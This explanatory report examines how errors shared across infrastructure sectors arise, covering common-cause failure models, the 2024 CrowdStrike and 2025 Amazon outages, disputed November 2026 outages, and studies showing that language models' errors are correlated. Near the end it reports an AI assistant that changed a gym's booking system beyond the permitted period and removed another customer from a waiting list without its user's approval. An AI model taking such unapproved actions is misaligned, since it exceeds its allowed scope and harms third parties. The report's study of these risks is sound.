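Reducing the error rate tenfold in each of the five sectors makes a joint failure 100,000 times less likely if errors are independent, but only ten times less likely if they have a shared cause. Five sectors that share the better model are still a million times as likely to fail together as five sectors with the higher error rate and independent errors.

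Even the tenfold reduction in joint failures depends on beta staying at 10%. Beta may rise, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors are more correlated. If the better model removed all the errors peculiar to one sector and none of the shared ones, each sector's error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and every operator would see that improvement in its own records. But the chance of a joint failure would stay at one in a thousand, and beta would have risen to 100%.

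Averages hide the problem too. If each sector has a 1% chance of an error each year, the expected number of sectors with an error is 0.05 a year, with or without the shared model. The chance that at least one sector has an error falls slightly with the shared model, from 4.9% to 4.5%, because the shared errors are bunched into fewer years. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses add up to the same total regardless of how the failures depend on each other, provided that the losses themselves don't change. In practice, simultaneous failures would probably make the losses larger. A water company whose pumps have failed can usually borrow generators and hire contractors, but there may be none to spare if electricity, telecommunications and transport are in trouble too.

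### Limits of the method

The largest simplification is the assumption that an error affects either one sector or all five. Rausand notes that the method cannot represent a shared cause that disables two or three items but not the others.

Suppose instead that a shared fault appears in one year out of ten and gives each sector a 10% chance of failing. Each sector's yearly chance of failure is still 1%, and when one sector fails, any other has a 10% chance of failing too, much as before. But the chance that all five fail is now one in a million, a thousand times lower than the beta-factor method gives. Nobody could tell from data on pairs of sectors which assumption is right. Lagos and Ávila found similar differences in larger systems. When they set several models to the same beta of 50% for each pair of components, the average number that failed in the first event in a system of 30 components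 ranged from about two to 15.

Despite this uncertainty, joint failure is still far more likely than it would be if errors were independent. Even one in a million is 10,000 times the independent figure, and the original method gives one in 10,000 even if beta is only 1%. The example therefore supports the claim that a small shared part can dominate the risk of a joint failure, but it does not support any particular estimate of that risk.

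Rausand also criticises the method for keeping the total failure rate constant. If an engineer lowers beta by removing a shared cause, the calculated rate of independent failures rises, although nothing has made them more common. The same problem arises when operators adopt a shared AI model. The model might reduce their own mistakes, attract attackers, or both, which would change the total as well as beta.

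The method was designed for similar devices doing similar jobs, such as a row of gas detectors. Five sectors are much less alike and would give a shared model different data and instructions, so a flaw that causes errors in one might never show up in another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the method to AI systems that share a model family, but it assumes a value for the shared part instead of measuring it. There is some evidence on how often AI models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, more than their pairwise agreement would predict. But a beta for infrastructure would have to count control errors, including those that staff or other software caught in time.

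Finally, the calculation leaves out cascades, so the one-in-a-thousand figure excludes every case in which an error in one sector causes a failure in the next. Hauge and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally exclude cascades because they affect different types of components, start with a failure in another component and don't fit the available models. They are also hard to identify in maintenance records.

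### A heatwave that causes both types of failure

Suppose a grid operator and a water company use the same AI model to plan for the next day. The model predicts 31°C, so both operators expect moderate demand. The grid operator leaves a power station shut for maintenance, and the water company leaves its main tank half full. The temperature then reaches 38°C. So far the failure is purely common-mode, because one wrong forecast led to both bad decisions and neither decision influenced the other.

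In the afternoon, air conditioners push demand above what the power stations can supply, and the grid operator cuts power to several districts for eight hours. The water company's pumps stop. A full tank would have lasted 12 hours, but the tank is only half full, so the taps run dry after six hours, two hours before the power returns. The loss of electricity has propagated to the water supply through a service dependency.

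If the grid operator alone had received a correct forecast, there would have been no power cut, and the pumps could have refilled the tank. If the water company alone had received one, its full tank would have outlasted the cut, though the districts would still have lost electricity. The taps ran dry because the shared forecast error caused the power cut and also depleted the tank, which would normally have stopped the failure from spreading to the water supply.

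Whether the incident is classed as a common-mode or propagated failure depends on which events an investigator counts as failures. The two planning decisions are a common-mode failure, but the loss of electricity caused the loss of water, which makes that a propagated failure. If the investigator called the whole incident a cascade, the water company might buy a generator and keep the faulty model, while calling it common-mode might lead the company to change its model and leave the pumps without backup power. Even a different model would not have helped if the error came from a weather service that supplied data to both companies.

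Estimating the two risks separately would also understate the danger. A shared forecast that is too low leaves the water company's tank half empty on the days when a power cut is most likely. The company might still conclude from its records that the tank is safe, because it has outlasted nearly every power cut, but it was full during most of them.

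## Simultaneous failures in several sectors and how to tell their cause

When airlines, banks and hospitals fail on the same day, one cause may have hit all of them (a common-mode failure), a failure in one may have spread to the others (a propagated failure), or they may have failed separately by coincidence. First reports rarely show which of these happened. Four kinds of evidence can help: the order of events, the components the operators share, a traceable path from one failure to another, and the normal rate of outages.

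| Evidence | Common cause | Spread | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Often nearly simultaneous, whoever supplies whom | The supplier fails first and its customers later, as their buffers run out | No pattern |
| Shared components | Operators with the component fail, and similar ones without it keep working | The operators need not share any | Any shared component was working |
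| Path | Each failure leads back to the same source | One operator's failure leads to the next | None |
| Rate of outages | Higher than usual | Higher than usual | About what chance would produce |

Each of these signs can mislead. A common cause can affect operators months apart, and failures that start almost together can still have spread from one operator to another, because a customer with no buffer fails almost as soon as its supplier does.

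Components shared by the failed operators are easy to find, because most large organisations run Windows and many rent computers from the same few cloud companies. It is more useful to check whether similar operators without the suspected component also failed. If they kept working, the component is probably to blame.

The strongest evidence that a failure spread is the path it took from one system to another, but investigators usually need logs to find that path, and operators seldom publish them. Without logs, the repair can still provide a clue. If restoring one system brings another back with no further work, the second probably depended on the first.

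### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where malicious software can't easily switch it off. The company regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that required its Falcon security software to check 21 values. Falcon had only 20, so it tried to read the 21st from memory it could not use. In an ordinary program, this error crashes only that program, but Falcon runs in the kernel, where the error stops the whole computer. Earlier files had not used the 21st value, so nobody had noticed the mismatch. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, but it sent these files to all customers at once.

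The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that provide essential services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, bank customers could not reach their accounts, and emergency call centres in several US states had trouble.

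Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. When one restarted, Windows loaded Falcon, Falcon read the same file, and the computer usually crashed again before it could download the correction. Technicians had to start machines in a limited mode, often one at a time, and delete the file by hand. Encrypted disks also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its software for assigning crews fell behind and could not catch up.

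The evidence for a common cause is unusually clear in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Windows computers without CrowdStrike's Falcon software kept working, and so did Apple and Linux computers that had it. Windows computers with Falcon were also unaffected if they were off during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was distributing the faulty update. The update could disable a bank's computers without an airline failing first.

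Hours before CrowdStrike sent its file, an unrelated faulty configuration change cut off storage in part of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the central United States, and Frontier Airlines had to halt flights. Many early reports treated the two events as one because both involved Microsoft products and grounded aircraft. The order of events is enough to separate them, since the Azure outage began before any customer had received the CrowdStrike file.

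Siloed control did not protect the airlines, banks and hospitals. None of them could operate another's systems, but each had allowed the same supplier to change its computers without asking. The damage was mostly to office computers, servers and display screens, not to the controllers that drive physical equipment.

### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon rents out computing from groups of data centres that it calls regions. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault began in its northern Virginia region, one of its oldest and largest. Amazon later published a detailed account of the fault.

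The fault concerned DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Programs find it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. Amazon's software keeps the addresses current by drawing up plans, which several identical update programs then apply. That night one update program ran unusually slowly and applied an old plan just after another had applied a newer one. The faster one then deleted old plans in a routine clean-up, including the plan that had just come back into use. This emptied the database's DNS entry, so programs could no longer find the database, and the automation could not repair the entry.

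Engineers restored the entry in a little over two and a half hours, but the fault had already spread. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers uses DynamoDB to keep track of them, and it had lost contact with many. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that attempts expired before they finished, which created more work. Later, a backlog of network settings caused health checks to fail on working servers, and Amazon's software took some of them out of use. Full recovery took about 14 and a half hours.

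The failure disrupted services for customers in many sectors, including those of Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority. Some of these organisations were an ocean away from the data centres.

Inside Amazon, this was a propagated failure that engineers could trace step by step. For customers it was also a common-mode failure, since they all lost the same supplier. The repair differed from the one in 2024 because the fault was in a service customers used, not in their own machines. Many recovered when Amazon did, without fixing anything themselves.

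Neither outage involved an AI agent. Shared software was already enough to spread a failure to several sectors, so agents would add to an existing kind of risk.

### Six outages in November 2026

A series of US outages in November 2026 is much harder to explain. It affected Apple, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (Gatz, 2026) lists most of the dates and the operators' initial explanations. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) gives Apple's initial explanation for its second outage.

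| Date | What failed | Operator's first explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Apple's iCloud mail, photos and sign-in | None |
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | An old server bug, exposed by routine network changes |
| 13 November | Radar and radio feeds at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres | A new router and a flood of data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking and some branches | A software bug |
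| 17 November (first report) | NSANet, the NSA's classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |
| Week of 16 November | Apple services again | An internal update |

The FAA failure stopped departures across the country for almost five hours. The banking trouble may have been narrower than it looked. Customers of several banks and of Zelle, a money transfer service, reported problems on 16 November. According to *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026), a Chase spokesperson said other banks were slow only in transactions with Chase. Zelle's owner said its network was fully operational. If both statements are right, one failure spread through payments, and customer complaints made it look like several. Gatz considers the question open.

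### Did rushed patches cause them?

On 17 November, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested a common explanation for the outages. He argued that AI can now find flaws in huge numbers of systems very quickly, and because attackers can use the same tools, companies and agencies feel they must install fixes (patches) at once, which puts great strain on systems not built for that pace. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that he named no affected system, gave no technical findings and established no common cause.

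The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws temporarily overwhelmed their systems, according to a summary in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Sun relied on three people familiar with the talks. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for", a remark also quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Warner's team said botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages".

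These reports may not be independent, since all of them could be based on the same private briefings. None includes a log, a patch number or a named witness from a bank.

Administration officials stressed that the outages were separate. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told House lawmakers that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that they were related. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said it was 98% certain that this was not a cyberattack and blamed new technology running on top of very old computer systems.

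Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check, rated the Sun's main claim misleading and the wider theory behind it unproven, on the grounds that explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. The bank's and the NSA's explanations do not contradict it, because a rushed patch can contain a software bug, and scheduled maintenance often consists of installing patches. Chase called its outage an isolated incident, but that is compatible with a bad patch at one bank.

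Experts still disagreed in late November. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that organisations had become much better at detecting flaws but had not sped up their fixes to match. His colleague Vasant Dhar said that "no one has fully explained anything". Nikesh Arora, whose company Palo Alto Networks sells security software, attributed only "some of the recent outages" to a large number of patches.

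### What later evidence showed

More detailed evidence has since appeared about two of the outages, and it fits the patch account poorly.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle traffic for Exchange Online, its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Healthy servers could have handled all three at once, but servers with the defect stopped responding under the load. The service then automatically redistributed traffic, much as power lines that disconnect under load shift that load to neighbouring lines. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a Microsoft executive called this a "cascading failure".

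The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026), who writes about Microsoft 365 for a living, ranks it among the biggest in the service's history.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary review partly attributed the outage to a software fix for its gateways that it had begun installing more than three months earlier. The outage is therefore a poor example of a failure caused by a patch rushed out that week. Microsoft also described it as unrelated to "cyber or AI".

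The ground stop fits even less well. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the FAA's network, stated on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fibre on one circuit had compounded the problem. This caused a "flooding" of messages that overwhelmed the network. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor had been replacing copper for years and that more than 70% of the planned work was complete.

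Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave senators a somewhat different account on 2 December. According to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*, he blamed a configuration error at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and said that L3Harris did not monitor the network adequately during the upgrade. He conceded that the FAA's own monitoring needed to improve. Duffy put more of the fault on the contractor, whose own account puts more of it on equipment. Both accounts describe an upgrade that went wrong, and neither mentions an urgent security fix.

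The bank, the NSA and Apple's second outage remain possible cases of a bad patch. Apple attributed its second outage to an "internal update", which could mean almost any change, and gave no cause for its first.

### Applying the signs to November

The timing of the failures does little to distinguish between the explanations. Microsoft's outage ended about four hours before the FAA's began, and the trouble at Chase started three days later. A single faulty file sent to everyone, as in 2024, would have caused failures much closer together. But if operators were all rushing to install different patches, their systems could easily have failed days apart.

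The failed systems have no known component in common. The operators describe a Windows defect specific to Exchange Online's configuration, a clash between routers, and a bug in a bank's own on-premises systems. There is no known path by which a failure could have spread from one organisation to another. The lack of a known path is good evidence against spread between Microsoft and the FAA, because their failures now have fairly detailed explanations, but it is weaker evidence against spread to or from the NSA, because the NSA's network is secret.

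Coincidence is harder to judge, because its probability depends on how many organisations people would have counted. Suppose that 50 organisations are prominent enough for a serious outage to make national news, and that each has one every two years on average. If the outages are independent, five or more will fall in the same calendar week about once every 130 years. With 200 such organisations, this will happen more than twice a year.

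Nobody decided in advance which failures would count. Tangermann adds an outage at United Airlines, and Gatz's article includes smoke at CIA headquarters, which firefighters traced to the heating and ventilation system. Reporters were probably also quicker to cover new failures after the first few. Grech (2026), in *Six Days in November*, concedes that failures cluster and that people who start counting "count everything", but finds coincidence unsatisfying as an explanation. Grech also notes that the United States has had only three nationwide ground stops, in September 2001, January 2023 and November 2026. This makes the FAA's failure remarkable, but it could still be unrelated to the others that week.

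### Patching as a shared task

Clayton and Warner could both be right. Each outage can have its own technical cause while a shared pressure makes all of them more likely. In the example with 200 organisations, about one week in 22 has five or more outages. If hurried patching doubled every organisation's outage rate, about one week in three would have that many, even though no outage would cause another and investigators would find a different fault each time.

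Security teams do have many more flaws to patch than they did a year earlier. Stanciuc cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 in October 2025. A team with 400 hours a month for testing would have had well over two hours for each fix in 2025 and about 17 minutes in 2026. This comparison is rough, because Microsoft bundles many fixes together and customers test the bundle. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic model.

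If this contributed to the outages, AI did so by giving many operators the same urgent task at the same time, without controlling anything. A map of service dependencies would not show this connection between Chase and the NSA, and an inventory of shared suppliers or of agents' permissions might not either. Software diversity would give less protection than usual, because two operators with entirely different software can both be short of time to test it. Slowing down is also risky, since attackers may exploit a known flaw while the operator is still testing the fix. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini interviewed, compares the disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack.

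Researchers could test the idea with operators' change records, which would show what each organisation installed before it failed, whether AI had found the flaw, and whether staff had cut the usual tests short. One outage caused by a rushed fix for a flaw that AI had found would establish that the mechanism exists. To show that it explains a cluster of outages, researchers would also need records from operators whose systems kept running. If those operators had installed as many fixes just as hastily, patching would be a poor explanation for the failures.

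## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Two operators that rely on the same faulty model can make the same mistake at the same time. Switching one of them to another vendor helps only if the two vendors' models make different mistakes. In the 1980s, software engineers hoped that ordinary programs written by different developers would make different mistakes, and they tested this.

### Programs written separately

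In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers had calculated the benefit by assuming that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

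Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases. In two of the cases, eight programs failed.

The shared faults turned up at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and did not blame the specification.

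Critics objected that the students had worked too casually. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also found that failures were not independent. Their own figures show that voting helped a great deal, and they never concluded that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the trial cases.

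| Result on one million cases | Knight and Leveson (students) | Ron and colleagues (AI agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three versions voting | About 40 | 131 |

Voting removed about 94% of failures for the students' programs and about two-thirds for the agents'. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three of the agents' programs, 11,844 never failed. The others failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a typical single version, so voting didn't help many of them. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and a model from another vendor would have to read the same text.

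A broader test gave a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

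### When the most accurate algorithm leaves everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that are each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

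If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiter might have had a different first choice from the algorithm's, and that person would still be available. In the model, when two equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. An independent ranking is therefore worth having even if it is slightly less accurate.

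The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. If one firm uses it, the other does better with its own recruiter. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the second firm does equally well with either. Both firms would still do better at that point if neither used the algorithm, because a rival with a less accurate ranking more often leaves a good candidate for the other firm to hire. If the algorithm is slightly better than this, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, but together they still hire worse candidates than their recruiters would have chosen.

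*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms acting in their own interest get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms there are. The proof requires, roughly, that each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order.

Infrastructure operators sometimes compete as these firms do, for example when two utilities choose among the same repair contractors after a storm. But a waterworks scheduling its pumps and a utility charging its batteries mostly don't compete for the same thing, so the main danger of sharing a model is still that it will be wrong for both.

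### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used three data sets. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042. In the third, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had guessed at random. On Helm the figures were 60% and 33%. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also tended to agree more, even when they shared neither a company nor a base architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer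 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both get a question wrong. For operators in different sectors, how often both fail matters more than whether their wrong answers match.

The study also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so errors explain only part of the gap, but applying to a different firm helped much less than it would have if the models had been independent.

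Forecasting is closer to what operators do when they plan ahead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have all since been superseded, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs.

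Spiro warns that the models' training data may have included some of the answers, since the questions went back as far as 2019. All three models were both correct and extremely confident in 27.1% of cases, which suggested a leak. Removing those questions barely changed the average correlation, which was then 0.78.

A bigger problem is that Spiro's measure of error counts unpredictable outcomes as mistakes. Two perfect forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be 50 points too low on heads and 50 points too high on tails. The 0.77 correlation therefore comes partly from events that nobody could have predicted, and it overstates how far the models share flaws.

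*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) largely avoids this problem by using estimation questions with fixed numerical answers. Errors of different models still correlated at 0.59. If n equally accurate models have an average error correlation of r, averaging their answers reduces random error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models would. At 0.59, thirty models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit the formula approaches as the number of models grows.)

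The estimation study did not find that models of the same family were noticeably more correlated than others, so a vendor's name may be a poor guide to whether models fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some reasons: vendors train on overlapping public data, adapt common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring independence again whenever a vendor updates a model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate diversity. An operator that changes vendors to comply with a rule requiring several suppliers might gain very little independence.

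### Shared flaws or hard questions

Models can fail together without sharing a flaw. Suppose that half the questions in a test are easy and two models always get them right, while each model gets 40% of the hard ones wrong. Each model's overall error rate is 20%, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Both are wrong on 8%, even if their errors on the hard questions are independent.

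Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies made too little allowance for how hard each question was. Two of them had helped to raise the original concern, Garg through the leaderboard study and Raghavan through the hiring model. They reanalysed the two leaderboards using an estimate of each question's difficulty. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face it shrank, but models still formed groups that seemed to reflect who had developed them more than which subjects they were good at.

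This correction can also hide real similarity, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models appeared almost uncorrelated because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of joint errors as independent, so researchers have to justify their baseline on other grounds.

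When two operators' AI models make the same mistake, the cause matters less for assessing the risk than for choosing a remedy. If two utilities both get the forecast wrong because a freak storm is hard to predict, both are unprepared, whether or not their models share training data. A model trained on different data may correct an error that comes from shared data, but if the problem is hard for every model, a full tank or a spare generator will probably help more than a model from a second vendor.

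### Training models to fail separately

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer can use one data set to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. For models that answer yes or no, they find that this depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from random choices made during training, such as a model's starting values. Training again on the same data with fresh random choices can then help. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that gets a given case wrong, and let ρ be the largest chance that a different sample of data would change the model's answer if the random choices stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that if q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the data are good enough that

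chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

For example, if q is 5% and ρ is 0.25%, then for at least 95% of possible data sets, the chance that four models all fail is at most about 1 in 2,000. This bound shrinks exponentially as the developer adds models, but training methods with such a low ρ can need far more data.

Other errors come from gaps in the data. If maintenance records contain no transformer that failed in a severe frost, four models trained on them may all miss the first one that does. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, fresh random choices cannot fix this and only more independent data can. In their worst case, reducing joint failures tenfold takes roughly the same amount of extra data each time. When data are limited, training two models on half the data each can lead to fewer joint failures than training one model on all of it and using it twice.

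Separate data may not be enough if both models start from the same pretrained model. Suppose half of the available pretrained models lead to a 20% error rate on some type of case and the other half lead to no errors. Two operators that pick their pretrained models independently will both be wrong 1% of the time, compared with 2% if they share one.

### Four checks in a row

Correlation between models' mistakes can matter a great deal when an operator uses several models to check one another. Suppose an electricity utility sends every proposed switching order through four AI checks, each of which misses 10% of dangerous orders. If the checks' mistakes are independent, all four will miss 0.1⁴ of dangerous orders, or one in 10,000.

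Now suppose that each later check misses half of the dangerous orders that have got past the checks before it. The share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%

which is 125 times as many. Each check could still miss exactly 10% when tested alone, so the utility would not discover the problem by testing them one at a time. Four correlated checks are still eight times better than one, but at this rate the utility would need eleven to match four independent ones.

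### From question sets to control tasks

In these studies, every model gets the same question. Operators in different sectors usually ask their models different questions, so the measured correlations probably overstate how often those models will fail together. The exception is when the operators need the same fact, such as tomorrow's temperature.

Multiple-choice tests also treat all wrong answers alike, a limitation noted in the leaderboard study. In a control system, running a pump at 52% of its capacity instead of 50% may do no harm, while stopping it could leave a district without water. A controller may correct a small error after its next reading, whereas an agent that works over several steps can build on its own mistake. Joint errors could therefore do more or less harm in control tasks than the test results suggest.

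The size of the system matters too. The longest of the students' programs had about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that many faults in large systems arise where components connect. Agents that link several systems would work at those points.

A better test would give models from several vendors the same recorded readings from a real plant and count how often two of them recommend a harmful action at the same moment. Even this test would reveal little about very rare failures. If two models both failed on one case in a billion, a test with a million cases would almost certainly miss it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require.

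## How an AI agent could carry an error between sectors

An AI agent can carry an error from one sector to another only if something connects the two (premise 3) and the error persists as it passes between them (premise 4). A few companies already run software that acts in two sectors at once. In experiments, errors have also passed quickly between AI agents, although none of those agents controlled infrastructure.

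### Software that already acts in two sectors

Mobile phone masts have backup batteries that sit idle most of the time. The Finnish telecoms company Elisa uses an AI system called Gridle to earn money from them. Elisa Industriq, the Elisa business that sells the system, says Gridle controls batteries at more than 2,000 mast sites, which together can store about 150 megawatt-hours. It charges them when electricity is cheap and offers their capacity in the markets that grid operators use to balance supply and demand. Elisa Industriq's *From Backup Batteries to Payback* adds that the system forecasts demand, prices and grid signals and manages charging in real time. Elisa Industriq (2026) announced in May that Elisa's Estonian company had deployed Gridle across its mobile network to help balance the national grid.

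Gridle discharges batteries itself rather than only advising when to do so. Each discharge changes both the reserve available to the grid and how long a phone mast could keep running in a power cut, so Gridle is a control coupling between electricity and telecommunications.

Software from the American company Emerald AI links electricity with computing. It can delay computing work or move it to another site when the grid is strained, and can coordinate this with a data centre's own batteries and generators (Fortune, 2026). *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes data centres where software can adjust power use within seconds to minutes, without operators stepping in. SiliconANGLE reports that the technology is in commercial use in California, where one data centre adjusted its entire load during a period of peak demand.

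These cases partly support premise 3. Both systems appear to be specialised optimisers that can take only a few actions, such as discharging a battery or pausing a computing job. Elisa's software sells into a market, and nothing in the company's description suggests that it can operate the grid company's own equipment. The accounts also come largely from the vendors, who have little reason to publicise failures.

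General-purpose agents have more varied tools, but the examples from electricity are less advanced. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from models that only analyse grid data to language-model agents that look up information, run engineering software and coordinate multi-step tasks. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes one such agent, GridDebugAgent, which can change generation, cut off customers and switch power lines, then recalculate the power flows to check whether the repair worked. Its developers tested it on 39 failures in simulated networks of 14, 30 and 57 nodes. It worked only on electricity and did not act on a live grid.

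In these examples, the software that spans two sectors is specialised, and the general-purpose agent with powerful tools works in one simulated sector. None of them is a language-model agent with permission to operate equipment in two sectors, the kind of agent that the strongest form of the argument predicts.

### One agent with permissions in two systems

An agent with permissions in two systems can carry an error from one to the other by taking its next action. It sends no message to another agent or operator, so nobody on the receiving side has a chance to question the command. The command can take effect as soon as the second system accepts it, which for a battery may be within seconds.

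According to an August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not undo the removal. The harm was small, but an agent with accounts at two infrastructure operators could take a similar shortcut.

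A more serious error could leave phone masts with less backup power. Elisa Industriq advertises up to 24 hours of it. Suppose a wrong price forecast led the software to sell half of that charge just before a blackout. The masts would then last up to 12 hours, and the error would have passed from electricity trading to telecommunications without any fault in the telephone network. The batteries could also be drained just when a blackout is more likely, because grid operators call on reserves when the grid is short of power.

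A minimum charge fixed in the battery's own controller, where the trading software cannot change it, would stop this error. Elisa Industriq says that trading does not compromise the network's uptime, so the company presumably keeps some charge in reserve.
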